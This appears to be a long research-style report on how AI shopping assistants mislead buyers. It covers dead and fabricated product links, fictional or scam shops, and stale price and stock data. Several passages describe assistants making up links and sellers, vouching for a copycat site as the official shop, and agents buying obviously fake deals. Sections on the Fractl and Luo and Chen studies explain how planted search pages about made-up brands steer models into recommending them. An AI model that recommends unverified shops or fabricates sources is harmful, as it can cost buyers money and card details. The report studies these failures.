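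Even when the links worked, assistants sometimes told buyers that a product was within their budget when its page showed a higher price. Price and customer reviews were among the requirements that the systems met least well, and in about 70% of the price failures, the product cost more than the buyer wanted to spend. Kim and colleagues suggest that changing prices and budgets that include shipping caused these failures. Agents also sometimes mistook the price of a promoted product elsewhere on the page for the main product's price.

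*The AI Consumer Index (ACE)*, Mercor's test from late 2025, found a similar problem in somewhat newer models. One of its criteria is whether the answer provides working purchase links. On shopping tasks, 20% of which involved compatible replacement parts, scores for this criterion ranged from 15% for GPT-5.1 to −54% for Gemini 3 Pro. Each failure subtracts one point, so a score of −54% means that Gemini 3 Pro failed at least 54% of the time.

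Under ACE's strict scoring, one bad link among several fails the whole criterion. If an answer has three links and each has an 80% chance of working, all three will work only 51% of the time, and the average score will be about 2%. GPT-5 and o3 could therefore score near zero, as they did, even if most of their links worked. Both models did much better on questions about video games, where GPT-5 scored 70% for links, compared with 4% for shopping. This suggests that the difficulty is largely with product pages rather than links in general.

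### Telling fabricated links from stale ones

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a way to distinguish fabricated links from stale ones, since both produce the same error message. The researchers' software requested each page and, if the request failed, searched for the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of saved web pages. They classified the link as stale if the archive had a copy, which showed that the page had once existed, and as fabricated if it had no copy from any date.

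They applied this test to ten systems' answers to 100 research questions on subjects such as finance and technology. Depending on the system, between 5% and 18% of the links were dead and between 3% and 13% were fabricated. Google's deep research agent, which searches at length and writes a long report, had the highest rates, with 18.5% dead and 13.3% fabricated. It averaged 113 links per question. OpenAI's equivalent averaged 41, of which 10.1% were dead and 3.5% were fabricated.

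Checking dead links for archived copies helps distinguish stale links from fabricated ones. Most of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent had archived copies, as one would expect if it had found real pages through an out-of-date search index. Four simpler OpenAI models produced roughly 110 dead links between them, and none had an archived copy. The archive is very unlikely to have missed every page if those links came from real searches, so the models were probably making up the addresses.

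Rao and colleagues also asked three models 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields, this time taking the links from the search records that accompanied the answers. Of the 168,021 links, 8.2% were dead. The rate ranged from 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is further evidence that search tools return dead addresses, as ordinary search engines sometimes do. Gemini's low rate also shows that a model family can do well with academic sources even if it does badly with shops.

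The archive test is much weaker for product pages. A shop may put up a page for a spare part, sell out and delete the page within weeks. The archive may never save a copy in that time, particularly if the shop is small or blocks automated visitors. Suppose an assistant gives 100 dead product links, 50 stale and 50 fabricated, and the archive holds copies of only 15 of the stale pages. The test would then classify 15 links as stale and 85 as fabricated.

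Rao and colleagues call their fabrication figures a lower bound, partly because they did not count pages that blocked their software. However, they acknowledge that gaps in the archive inflate the figures.

Data from Amani and colleagues, the Max Planck team that studied donated conversations, suggest that these gaps can be large. The team used a similar test and also recorded whether each cited link had appeared in the assistant's search results. In the ChatGPT conversations, 5,756 links from the search results were dead, and 55% of them had no archived copy. The test counts that 55% as fabricated, but the model did not make them up, because they came from the search results. Most had probably existed, since a search engine normally lists only pages it has visited. Bad addresses from the search tool may account for some of the rest.

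### Why the estimates differ so much

Amani and colleagues found that 1% to 2% of the links cited in conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek were fabricated. The share was lower for Grok. The table compares their results with the others, and its last column includes both stale and fabricated links.

| Study | Links that the researchers tested | Fabricated | Dead for any reason |
|---|---|---|---|
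| Kim and colleagues | Product recommendations from ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity | Not separated | 18% to 49% |
| Rao and colleagues | Research answers from ten systems | 3% to 13% | 5% to 18% |
| Amani and colleagues | Citations in everyday conversations on four platforms | 0.3% to 1.9% | 0.5% to 3.5% |

The task is probably the most important difference. Everyday conversations include many questions that an assistant can answer by citing a large, stable website. Only 1% of the links that ChatGPT cited without having retrieved them were fabricated, slightly less than the 2% for links from the search results. Wikipedia was by far the most common site among the unretrieved links. A Wikipedia address usually just repeats the article's title, so a model can often write it correctly from memory. This does not show that a model can also remember an Amazon code. Amani and colleagues did not report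 link errors separately for shopping.

The studies also counted errors differently. Amani and colleagues counted a link as dead only if the server returned a 404 or 410 code, which means the page is missing. They classed timeouts, blocked requests and other server errors as unverifiable, and these made up about 10% of ChatGPT's links. Rao and colleagues counted most of those errors as dead links, but not refusals of access. If every unverifiable ChatGPT link were dead, the share of its links that were dead would rise from 3.5% to about 14%. That is very unlikely, because only 11% were dead when Rao and colleagues opened 600 links of uncertain status in a full browser. At that rate, ChatGPT's share would be between 4% and 5%.

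Newer systems also seem to do better, though the evidence is mixed. Amani and colleagues tested models from 2026 and found one fabricated link among the 526 that GPT-5.3-chat took from its search results, and five among 4,364 for Grok-4.3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 121 among 6,790, or 1.8%, no better than the rate in the donated Claude conversations. These tests again used questions of every kind.

An error rate also depends on which links are counted. Amani and colleagues counted every cited link, including those that support a passing remark. In AgenticShop, every link was supposed to lead to the page where the buyer could get the product, so each failure spoiled a recommendation. If an assistant answers a question about bread machines with nine good links to reviews and one dead link to the paddle, its error rate is 10%, but the owner still can't buy the paddle.

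When a current assistant looks for an uncommon product, the rate of dead links is probably between the 3.5% in the ChatGPT conversations and the 18% for ChatGPT Search in AgenticShop. This is a tentative guess, and a test of current models on product links could easily prove it wrong.

### Checking links before the user sees them

Software can easily detect a dead link, unlike most errors in an answer. Rao and colleagues released urlhealth, an 83-line tool that sorts links into four groups. It labels a link live if the page loads normally. If the server returns a 404 error, the tool looks for an archived copy and labels the link stale if it finds one or probably fabricated if it doesn't. It labels everything else unknown, including blocked requests and timeouts.

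Three models each answered 435 expert questions with this link-checking tool. They could check their links, replace the bad ones and check again. According to the paper's text, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The improvement requires a model that acts on the tool's results, and a smaller model kept proposing links that the tool had rejected.

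The headline result of under 1% for all three models is slightly too favorable. The paper's outcome table shows that 0.6% of GPT-5.1's final links were stale and another 1.8% were probably fabricated, a total of 2.4%. The totals for Gemini and Claude were 0.7% and 0.5%. Another 10% to 20% of each model's links were classed as unknown. If 11% of those were dead, as in the check of 600 links, the real totals would be roughly 2% to 3% for Gemini and Claude and 4% to 5% for GPT-5.1. That would still be a large improvement for a simple tool.

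Testing links before showing them would probably help less with shopping, because many retailers block automated visitors and more links would be impossible to test. An assistant would have to choose between showing those links and dropping shops that may have exactly the right part. Showing the link with a note that the assistant could not open it seems better than hiding the shop or presenting the page as checked.

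A complementary approach is to have the model pick a search result by its number and let ordinary software insert the stored address, so that the model never writes addresses itself. This prevents invented Amazon codes, but not dead links that are already in the search results. DeepSeek attaches citations only to addresses from its search results, and about 2.7% of its cited links were still dead. That is a rough estimate of the share that would remain. Combining the two methods should work better than using either alone.

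### Working links to the wrong product

A link checker tests whether a page loads, not whether it sells the right product. Some shops redirect visitors from a discontinued product's address to their front page or to a newer model. Others show "product not found" on a page that the server reports as normal. The checker counts all of these as live links, along with a page that sells the BM-250 paddle. It also accepts a list of search results, which is often what buyers got when a link in AgenticShop opened the wrong kind of page.

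AgenticShop scored shopping recommendations against checklists of buyers' requirements. When the buyer gave the exact name of a grocery product, ChatGPT Search's recommendations met 38% of the checklist on average, and 43% in the cases where every link worked. For Perplexity, the figure rose from 23% to 39%. These results suggest that removing dead links would considerably help a system that produces many of them, but most of the requirements would remain unmet. The checklists were demanding and included tastes that GPT-5-mini had inferred from past purchases, so a product that failed some items was not necessarily wrong.

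To score the answers, Kim and colleagues had to check the products as well as the links. Their software saved images of the whole page, extracted details such as the brand, price and delivery options, and used GPT-5-mini to check whether the product met each requirement. They compared its judgments with those of people on 50 examples using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. Kappa was 0.73 between the software and the human judges, and 0.77 between the human judges themselves.

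Agreement fell to 0.38 when GPT-5-mini received only the link, and was 0.44 when it received the link and the images but no extracted details. An assistant could run the full check on its own recommendations before showing them, though this would take longer than testing whether a link loads. The check would catch the wrong paddle only if the shop's page stated which machines the part fits.

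## Sellers that do not exist and shops that are fraudulent

A page that offers the right paddle may still belong to a fraudulent shop. Assistants that search the web now seem to invent few sellers, but they name fraudulent shops often enough to be a risk. In a test from September 2026, about 9% of answers about where to buy a brand contained a risky website, and about 5% of all answers recommended one.

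Brackwell & Tarn could be a bad recommendation in three ways. The model may have made up the name. The assistant may have taken the name from pages that somebody published about a company that does not exist. Or Brackwell & Tarn may be an honest dealer, but the link leads to a criminal's copy of its website. An invented name usually wastes only the buyer's time, because there is no checkout, but a buyer who uses a copied website can lose money and have their card details stolen.

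### Sellers that the model invented

The best-known example of an invented shop is weaker evidence than it seems. In The Verge's *ChatGPT is getting better for shopping*, the journalist Jay Peters described a demonstration OpenAI gave him in April 2025. He asked how ChatGPT would handle the Nintendo Switch 2, a games console that was not yet out. The answer listed Nintendo's own shop among the retailers that had quickly sold out, although that shop had not started selling the console. It also listed third-party sellers, including a $710 listing on eBay and a platform called "Store Collectibles", which Peters had never heard of and could not find on Google.

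Landymore retold Peters's story for Futurism in *ChatGPT Is Already Bungling Product Recommendations*, writing that the chatbot "seemingly invented other retailers out of thin air". Peters had not written that ChatGPT invented the platform, and he noted that the version he saw was still in development.

He may be right, but a failed Google search is weak evidence that the shop was invented. Google may not list a new or very small shop, and a name made of two common words is hard to find among other results. "Store Collectibles" could also have been a seller's name on a marketplace, a page heading that the model wrongly reported as a shop's name, or a scam site that soon disappeared.

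The failed Google search is weak evidence that the platform was invented. Suppose an assistant names 100 obscure shops, 5 of them invented, and Google fails to find those 5 and a tenth of the 95 real ones. About 15 shops would then be impossible to find, but only a third of those would be invented. These numbers are assumptions, but the search would be convincing only if invented shops were common or Google hardly ever missed a real one. The link would have been better evidence, because a working shop at that address would have proved that the platform existed, while an address that nobody had ever registered would have strongly suggested that it was invented.

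Assistants still sometimes invent whole shops, though nobody seems to have measured how often. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) describes a test by Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeits, in which chatbots sometimes made up regional stores for brands that had none. Invented shops are probably much rarer than they were when assistants answered only from what they had learned in training, because search-equipped models take most of their material from the pages they retrieve.

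### Fictional companies in the search results

A model that takes company names from retrieved pages can still recommend a company that does not exist if one of those pages describes it. The clearest experiment on this is in Fractl's *Where AI recommendations actually come from* (2026). Researchers at Fractl, a marketing agency, asked nine models to recommend providers of two kinds of business software and gave them six search results that the researchers had written. Five results described real competitors. The sixth described either a small real company or an invented one with no website or customers.

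The researchers varied where this result appeared in the list and whether it was a dull directory entry or a glowing review. They also varied the introduction to the results. One version invited the model to use the results, and another told it to recommend only providers it was confident existed. Each model completed 672 runs, for a total of 6,048.

| Models | Recommended the fictional company when invited to use the results | When told to recommend only providers they were confident existed |
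|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi | 94% to 100% | 0% to 4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94% to 100% | 78% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 | 56% to 65% | 0% to 4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 31% | 0% to 4% |

The 100% figure is the chance that a model recommends a fictional company after receiving a page about it, not the chance that a shopper will come across one. Fractl did not test whether a real search engine would return such a page, and its test covered business software, which is a different market from spare parts. Claude Fable 5 left the company out, with a warning, in 69% of the runs and listed it in the rest, so ConsumerAffairs was too generous in writing that the model consistently identified the company as unverifiable.

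In a separate part of the study, the researchers asked Claude Haiku about 12 invented companies, and in 48 attempts it never claimed to know one. Yet despite having no knowledge of the fictional company, Haiku was among the models that recommended it almost every time a search result described it. The nine models added few names of their own, between 0.02 and 0.70 brands per answer on average, which supports the view that models rarely invent sellers when they have search results.

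Fractl sells tools that help companies appear in AI answers, so it benefits when clients worry about those answers. It disclosed this and published its data. The instruction to be careful also led some of the mid-range models to leave out real but obscure companies, and a small parts dealer would be one of these.

Luo and Chen (2026), at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and EPFL in Switzerland, studied the same weakness in *One Polluted Page Is Enough* and had no obvious commercial interest. They saved real search results for 225 products and replaced a real brand with a made-up one. When three of the ten pages for a product carried the made-up brand, twelve models recommended it in 13% to 74% of cases. The main test was in Chinese, but in a smaller English version, eight of the models scored within ten percentage points of their Chinese results.

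However, unlike Fractl, Luo and Chen found that asking models to be skeptical did not help. Among the proprietary models, it raised the share of fake recommendations by an average of 24 percentage points. The number of pages may explain the difference. Only one result mentioned Fractl's fictional company, so a model that looked for confirmation found none, while Luo and Chen's test had three pages that agreed with each other. The wording of the instructions also differed, which could explain the results too. Either explanation would make a simple warning to the model an unreliable safeguard.

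Both experiments kept their fictional companies off the public web. In *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment*, Makosiewicz (2025) instead set up a website for a nonexistent luxury paperweight company and published three made-up stories about it. Almost every AI tool he tested repeated some of the false information. According to PPC Land's *What Ahrefs fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search*, Google's Gemini and AI Mode at first did not treat the company as legitimate, but their answers changed once other websites mentioned it. Makosiewicz works for Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools. His test concerned false statements about a company more than recommendations to shoppers, but it shows that the problem also occurs outside simulated search results. Luo and Chen cite a March 2026 China Central Television broadcast about businesses that had pushed a fake brand into the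 recommendations of Chinese assistants.

### Copies of real shops

Most of the reported losses involve brands that buyers already know, rather than invented names or companies. In June 2026, the Guardian reported that Ask Silver, a service that checks suspected scams, had found links in ChatGPT's shopping results to copies of the websites of two British companies, the shoe and bag brand Russell & Bromley and the home furnishings retailer Dunelm. According to TechSpot, someone who asked ChatGPT for popular Russell & Bromley bags could receive a list of styles, prices and links, and some of the links led to the copies. These sites accepted orders, delivered nothing and stole payment details.

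Only the web address distinguishes such a copy from the original, and a buyer may not know the correct address. Ask Silver found examples but did not measure how common they are. It also has an interest in publicizing scams because its business is checking for them.

*I got scammed out of $150 shopping via ChatGPT*, a first-hand account by Tom's Guide AI editor Amanda Caswell, includes OpenAI's response. The company said it knew of "a small number of potentially deceptive sites" in ChatGPT's shopping-related results but gave no figure. It said it had acted against the sites it had identified and was improving its safeguards.

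Caswell ordered a swimsuit and shorts from what she took to be the official website of a popular swimwear company. When nothing came, she contacted the real company, which had never received her order. The website had few of the usual warning signs. It was well written, and its 50% discount seemed good but not absurd. She noticed the missing contact page only when she went back to ask about her order.

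Sometimes an assistant finds evidence of fraud and gives it too little weight. In *Cozy Sweater, Cold Scam*, Squire, a researcher at the security software company F-Secure, tried OpenAI's shopping research tool days after its release. She described a green sweater with sheep on it, which she had seen advertised by a known network of scam shops, and gave part of the shop's name. ChatGPT identified the sweater and reported that it cost $59.99, down from $199, in a retirement sale with only six left. It also mentioned some negative reviews and suggested paying by credit card.

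In Squire's test, ChatGPT had read complaints about the scam shop but still passed on the discount and the low stock as facts. A scam shop can invent a low stock count to hurry the buyer. Squire had pointed ChatGPT toward the shop, so her test does not show that it would have suggested the shop to someone who just wanted a sweater.

### How often assistants name risky shops

Podqi's test gives the best available estimate. In two rounds in September 2026, Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands, including Lululemon, Birkenstock, Stüssy and Le Creuset, and collected 6,795 answers. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that the questions included which websites were best for buying a brand and whether the brand shipped internationally.

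Risky websites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, or about 9% overall. Of the answers that contained one, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned against it. Across all answers, about one in 20 recommended a risky site and fewer than one in 100 warned against one.

ChatGPT gave a warning in 24% of its risky answers. If each assistant supplied a third of the answers, ChatGPT gave most of the warnings, and Perplexity and Gemini together warned the user only about 3% of the time. Gemini therefore seems safer because it names fewer risky sites, not because it flags them once they are in the answer.

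Perplexity once named an unrelated website as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy. The site's address was the brand's name with "us" in front of it. Perplexity called the site "the best starting point for guaranteed authentic items", according to Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026). Only a page from the brand itself could have justified that guarantee.

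There are several reasons to be careful with these percentages:

- Podqi's definition of a risky site was broad. It included shops that impersonated brands, sellers of suspected counterfeits and abandoned web addresses. An abandoned address cannot take anyone's money until somebody buys it.
- Any mention counted, including a warning. The 5% of answers that recommended a risky site is therefore a better measure of the danger than the 9%.
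- Podqi wrote the questions in advance, and some of them concerned regional shops, which are a known weak point. Real shoppers may ask such questions less often. The test also did not show how many people clicked a link or lost money.
- Podqi sells protection against counterfeits, so a high figure is good for its business, and it decided which sites were risky.

Focal News, drawing on CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026), reports a Podqi figure that more than 18% of answers drew on a fake, infringing or invalid website. This is much higher than the 9%, but it appears to cover a wider category, so the two figures do not contradict each other. The 9% is closer to what matters to a buyer.

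Antipov reported that the share of answers with risky sites fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second. The assistants may have improved between rounds, but two rounds within a month are not enough to establish a trend. Google and OpenAI told journalists they were working on accuracy and protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity pointed to its strong results in independent tests and acknowledged that no system is perfectly accurate.

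### From invented addresses to malicious ones

Two studies by Netcraft, a security company that sells brand protection, suggest how the problem has changed. In 2025, Netcraft asked a language model that could not browse the web where to log in to 50 well-known brands. The model gave 131 addresses, 34% of which did not belong to the brand. According to *AI hallucinations are now a cybersecurity threat*, 29% of the 131 were inactive or unregistered and 5% belonged to unrelated businesses. Cybersecurity News' *AI Tools Direct Users Phishing Sites* attributes the errors to both GPT-4.1 and Perplexity. But Perplexity searches the web, so its one reported error, a link to a fake Wells Fargo login page, was probably a separate finding.

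Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) describes the second study. In June 2026, researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the login and account pages of large banks and retailers. They found malicious links in 1.7% of the answers.

It would be wrong to conclude that the risk fell from 34% to 1.7%, because the studies measured different things.

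| | 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | A model without web search | Four search assistants |
| Sample | 131 addresses | 2,905 answers with 20,706 links |
| What counted as a failure | The brand did not control the site | The link was malicious |
| Failure rate | 34% of addresses | 1.7% of answers, 0.28% of links |

The definition of failure affects the comparison between 2025 and 2026 most. Unregistered addresses counted as errors in 2025, but dead links did not in 2026. The published breakdown of the 2025 errors contains no live scam sites, so the 2025 rate may have been close to zero by the 2026 definition. The 2026 figures correspond to roughly 58 malicious links in 49 answers, each leading to a site an attacker controlled. The share of wrong addresses has almost certainly fallen since 2025, but the remaining errors are more dangerous.

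Retrieval explains both changes because it prevents many accidental errors but exposes the model to deliberate deception. When a model guesses an address and gets it wrong, a criminal profits only if they already own that address or guess it too and register it. When a model takes addresses from search results, scammers can mislead it by publishing pages that match what shoppers ask for. They have a strong incentive to do this, and have long used such pages to deceive users of ordinary search engines.

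Netcraft's 1.7% is much lower than Podqi's 9%, even though both companies tested assistants in 2026. Netcraft asked mainly about login pages of very large brands, and those pages are easy to find. Podqi asked where to buy things, included smaller brands and also counted counterfeits and abandoned addresses, so its result is more relevant to shoppers. Netcraft did find one fake shop when its researchers asked for the official website of Kohl's, an American department store chain. An assistant recommended a copy that may have used AI-generated images.

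### Why small, defunct and regional brands suffer most

In Podqi's test, risky links appeared about twice as often when the question was about a smaller brand. This is probably partly because the model learned less about such brands in training and has less to compare a retrieved page with. Luo and Chen found a similar pattern with made-up brands. The models in their study recommended them in 23% of cases for phones and computers, where a few famous companies dominate, and in 82% for restaurants.

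A smaller brand also has fewer genuine pages to compete with a copy. A search for Lululemon returns the company's own site, large retailers and years of news coverage, so a single fake shop is unlikely to stand out. 365 Retail notes that a small high-street shop may be visible online only through its website and a Google Business listing. It cites an analysis by Searchable that found inaccurate answers about retailers in 10% of cases for Perplexity, 5% for Gemini and 4% for ChatGPT. Searchable has a commercial interest in the subject and measured inaccuracy rather than fraud, but Perplexity also came last in Podqi's analysis.

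Criminals may also prefer smaller targets. Scamwise's *Online Scam Storefronts Are the #1 Thing People Check* reports that fake shops overwhelmingly copied mid-size brands and rarely household names. Scamwise sells scam checks, and its data covers only the sites that people were suspicious enough to submit. People may be less sure of a mid-size brand's correct address and so check it more often. Large retailers such as Dunelm and Kohl's have also been targeted.

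When a retailer closes its website, the genuine page that should outrank a copy disappears, but people keep searching for the name. Landymore, writing about Ask Silver's findings, described the sites in ChatGPT's results as copies of defunct websites of well-known brands. If the registration for the retailer's old web address lapses, anyone can buy the address, and any page or answer that still recommends it will send shoppers to the new owner. This is presumably why Podqi counted abandoned addresses as risky.

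Questions about regional shops led to risky addresses in 16% of Podqi's answers, compared with 9% overall. When a shopper asks for a brand's Canadian website and none exists, the closest match may be a scam site whose address combines the brand's name with the country's. The brand's genuine international site matches less well because its address does not include "Canada". The model can also guess an address that combines the two names without searching.

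Copies are also cheap to make, and Focal News reports that scammers can now build one in hours. Spokeo, a company that collects and sells data about people, had identified 65 fake shops imitating 60 brands by mid-November 2026. *AI makes it easier to code websites including ones that scam consumers* (McCarty Carino, 2026) reports that Netcraft found 100,000 AI-generated websites impersonating almost 200 brands. The low cost matters most for small brands, because a scammer who once needed many victims to recover the cost of a website can now profit from a few.

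### When an agent does the buying

A shopper who receives a bad link can still notice something wrong before paying, but not if an AI agent completes the purchase. *AI Shoppers Bought An Obviously Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports a test in which nine models did Christmas shopping in 6,156 runs. They bought the fake deal in 37% of the runs, and only Claude Opus never bought it. If each model did the same number of runs, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average.

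The most useful part of this result is the difference between models, which shows that an agent can avoid at least one obvious trap every time, so letting software shop does not make such purchases inevitable. The 37% does not predict how often agents will lose their users' money, because the test deliberately showed every model a fake deal and most real shopping trips would not include one. A fake discount is also not necessarily the same as a fake shop. Manic publishes the website No Hacks and writes for Search Engine Journal, a trade publication for online marketers, so he has a professional interest in how AI agents treat online shops.

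An earlier experiment by Microsoft and Arizona State University suggests one reason agents fall for such offers. Sumsub (2025), a company that sells identity checks, describes a simulated market with 100 buying agents, 300 selling agents and fake money. When given a large set of search results, the buyers tended to accept the first offer that seemed good enough without comparing the rest. Malicious sellers easily deceived them with tactics such as fake reviews. Microsoft sells AI assistants, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate their weaknesses. OECD's *Microsoft's AI Agents in Simulated Marketplace Fall for Scams and Show Vulnerabilities* (2025) does not class the experiment as an AI incident, because nobody was harmed.

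### Filtering out fraudulent shops

Assistants already block some bad sites. Netcraft cites a Fudan University study in which AI search engines filtered out 99.78% of traditional search-spam attacks. Content written to influence AI systems got into answers about twice as often. Even a filter with a high success rate can let many scams through if scammers publish enough sites.

The simplest additional measure is to check each unfamiliar shop against databases of known scams, as Squire recommends. She also wants assistants to give more weight to complaints, which would have helped with the sheep sweater. But these databases list only sites that somebody has already reported, and Squire acknowledges that scammers can rename and reopen a shop faster than the databases are updated. Reports from victims have the same weakness. Caswell had already paid when she found out that the swimwear shop was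 fake. OpenAI could remove that shop from its results, but the scammer could open another at a new address.

When the buyer names a brand, an assistant could check a verified list of brands' official addresses and authorized sellers, and label every other shop that uses the brand's name as unconfirmed. This should have caught the false Stüssy site, however new or convincing it was. The list would need regular updates as companies close or change hands, or the assistant would eventually direct people to abandoned addresses.

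No such list can show whether an unfamiliar dealer like Brackwell & Tarn is honest. Luo and Chen tried two filters that require outside confirmation. Both reduced fake recommendations, but they also suppressed between 52% and 79% of the legitimate ones. Ranking pages by the credibility of their source did less harm to legitimate recommendations, but it removed only about a sixth of the fakes. For obscure products, it is probably better to show the shop and state plainly that the assistant found no independent evidence about it. Podqi's results suggest that assistants rarely do this.

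Buyers face the same difficulty when they check for themselves. Nicole Franco of Fractl told ConsumerAffairs that she would not buy from a company if all the information about it led back to a single source. This is sensible advice for a large purchase, but it would also rule out some honest parts dealers with few customers. If the owner of the BM-210 risks buying an $18.50 paddle, paying by credit card usually lets them dispute the charge if the parcel never arrives.

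## Out-of-date stock, prices and models

An assistant can find the right product at an honest shop, give a working link and still be wrong about whether it is in stock. Assistants seem to get stock wrong more often than price. In a September 2026 test, 85% of the price answers that researchers could check were correct, while in a test published in January, assistants failed more than half of the questions about availability. Direct data from merchants can reduce both kinds of error, but it often leaves out second-hand goods, small dealers and discontinued parts.

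### Why yesterday's page cannot settle today's stock

The size and shape of the BM-210 paddle never change, so an old page that gives them is as reliable as a new one. But availability depends on the seller, the time, the buyer's location and often the exact version of the product. Brackwell & Tarn might have one paddle left at noon and none five minutes later, and it might ship to Ohio but not to Ontario. A shoe can be available in size 10 and sold out in size 11, with both sizes listed on the same page.

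The claim that the paddle is in stock can come from the model's training, a saved copy of the shop's page, the live page or a product feed. To see how much the age of the source matters, suppose that 2% of the products in stock sell out each day and nobody restocks them. The ages in this table are hypothetical examples.

| Source of the claim | Age | "In stock" claims that would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
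| Training | 1 year | 99.9% |
| Saved page | 30 days | 45% |
| Product feed | 1 day | 2% |
| Live page | 1 minute | Almost none |

Most shops restock, so the figures for the older sources are too high for ordinary goods. They are more realistic for discontinued parts, which shops won't restock once they sell out.

When an assistant answers from its training data, the information is at least as old as the end of training and may be years older. Amplifying's *Why AI Product Recommendations Keep Changing*, which compared ChatGPT with Google's AI Mode and appears to date from 2025, found that ChatGPT answered 64.1% of product queries from training data alone. The share is probably lower now, because shopping questions often lead to a search.

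A saved page is as old as the search engine's last visit. For a busy shop, a copy only a few hours old can already be wrong. Google tells merchants that prices and availability may change several times a day during big sales such as Black Friday. A small parts dealer's stock changes more slowly, but search engines probably visit its pages less often too.

The live page is the best evidence if the assistant can open it and the page contains the facts. Some shops prevent assistants from opening their pages. The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026) reports that BeSeenByAI, a company that helps websites appear in AI answers, examined 1,101 pricing pages and found that 32.8% showed no price to an automated reader. Roughly four in ten of these omissions were deliberate, for example because the price depended on a sales call, and the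 rest were accidental.

The researchers then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity for prices from 136 websites that showed none. Even with web search on, 78.5% of the answers gave a price. Some of those prices may have been right, because an assistant can find a price on another site, but about a third of the answers did not cite the company's own website. Many of the pages seem to have been for software subscriptions, so missing prices are probably less common among shops that sell physical goods.

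Even a live page may show an assistant different stock from what the buyer would see. Some retailers show different stock to visitors in different places, and an assistant's program may connect from a data center far from the buyer.

### What a merchant sends and what happens between updates

A product feed lets a merchant send facts in fixed fields, so the assistant doesn't have to interpret a web page. OpenAI's *Product feed schema* asks for one row for each item a customer can buy, so every size of a shoe has its own row, with its own price and stock status. Each row must include an identifier, title, description, web address, brand, seller, image, availability, price and two fields for countries. A manufacturer's part number is optional, although it may be the most useful field for a spare part.

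Availability has five possible values: in stock, out of stock, pre-order, back order and unknown. The schema has no field for the stock at a particular branch or the number of units left, so a shop with one paddle sends the same value as a shop with a thousand. Merchants cannot schedule a change in advance. If a sale ends at midnight, the sale price stays in OpenAI's records until the merchant sends a new one.

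Suppose that Brackwell & Tarn sends a feed to OpenAI:

1. At 2 a.m., the shop's software writes its whole catalog to a file and uploads it over the previous day's version. OpenAI recommends doing this at least once a day.
2. OpenAI waits until the upload has finished and processes the file. Its record shows the paddle in stock at $18.50.
3. At 9 a.m., a customer buys the last paddle. The shop's own database changes immediately, but OpenAI's record does not, so ChatGPT may offer the paddle for another 17 hours.
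4. At 2 a.m. the next day, the shop uploads a file that marks the paddle as out of stock. OpenAI's record is correct again once it has processed the file.

If sales happen evenly through the day, a sold-out product will stay in the records for about 12 hours on average.

The delay can grow from hours to two weeks if a shop leaves sold-out products out of its file instead of marking them as sold out. When a product is missing from the file, OpenAI keeps its last record for up to 14 days so that products don't disappear when part of an upload arrives late. ChatGPT could therefore list the paddle as in stock for about two weeks after the last one sold, even though the shop had uploaded a correct list of its remaining products every night.

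It is unclear how much more often than daily merchants can send updates. OpenAI's *Agentic Commerce* documentation recommends one full file a day, plus updates through an API during the day. However, Productsup's *OpenAI Product Feed*, a help page from a company that prepares feeds for merchants, reports that OpenAI has withdrawn the API method for main product feeds until at least late 2026. commercetools' *Implement the OpenAI module* still tells merchants that OpenAI accepts updates every 15 minutes. That may be true of some connections, but merchants may not send files that often, and ChatGPT may not show the changes right away.

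OpenAI says on its help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* that it gets prices from third-party providers, and that merchants' changes to prices or shipping terms may take some time to appear. It is working on faster updates and asks users to report errors. It also tells buyers to check with the merchant the final price, including tax and shipping, and whether their size or color is available. The price ChatGPT first shows usually comes from the first merchant on its list, which may not be the cheapest.

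According to the same page, merchants can apply for a direct feed so that ChatGPT "always reflects the most up-to-date information" about their products. That claim is too strong, given the 14-day rule and the daily schedule. A direct feed should still clearly improve on a page that a search engine saved last month.

### Google's checks and its 60 billion listings

As a further safeguard, Google's crawlers (programs that visit web pages automatically) compare the product data merchants send to Merchant Center with the shops' own pages. If a merchant's file gives a price of $4 and the product page shows $3, Google changes its record to $3. According to Google's *Allow Merchant Center to update product information automatically*, the same process can correct sale prices, availability and condition.

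Google makes this correction only when it visits the page, and it advises merchants not to use it as their main way of updating data. For local inventory ads, which show what shops near the user sell, Google offered automatic corrections only for price, at least in 2024. It did not correct stock status, which matters most to a buyer who wants the paddle this afternoon.

Product listings also go into the Shopping Graph, the database of products and sellers behind AI Mode, Google's AI search service. Google's *The AI platform shift and the opportunity ahead for retail* reports that the database has more than 50 billion listings, with more than 2 billion refreshed every hour. Search Engine Land's *Google Search Universal Cart, expands UCP and AP2* reports that the total has since grown to 60 billion.

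In *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping*, Google cites the hourly updates as a reason that "you can trust you're seeing fresh information". They do not guarantee this for any particular product. At 2 billion updates an hour, Google could refresh each of its 60 billion listings every 30 hours, but it probably refreshes popular products more often. If nine-tenths of the updates went to the most popular 1% of listings, those would get one about every 20 minutes, while the rest would wait about 12 days. Google has not published how it divides the updates, but a bread-machine paddle is unlikely to be among the products it refreshes most often.

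### Why "wrong 86% of the time" is a misreading

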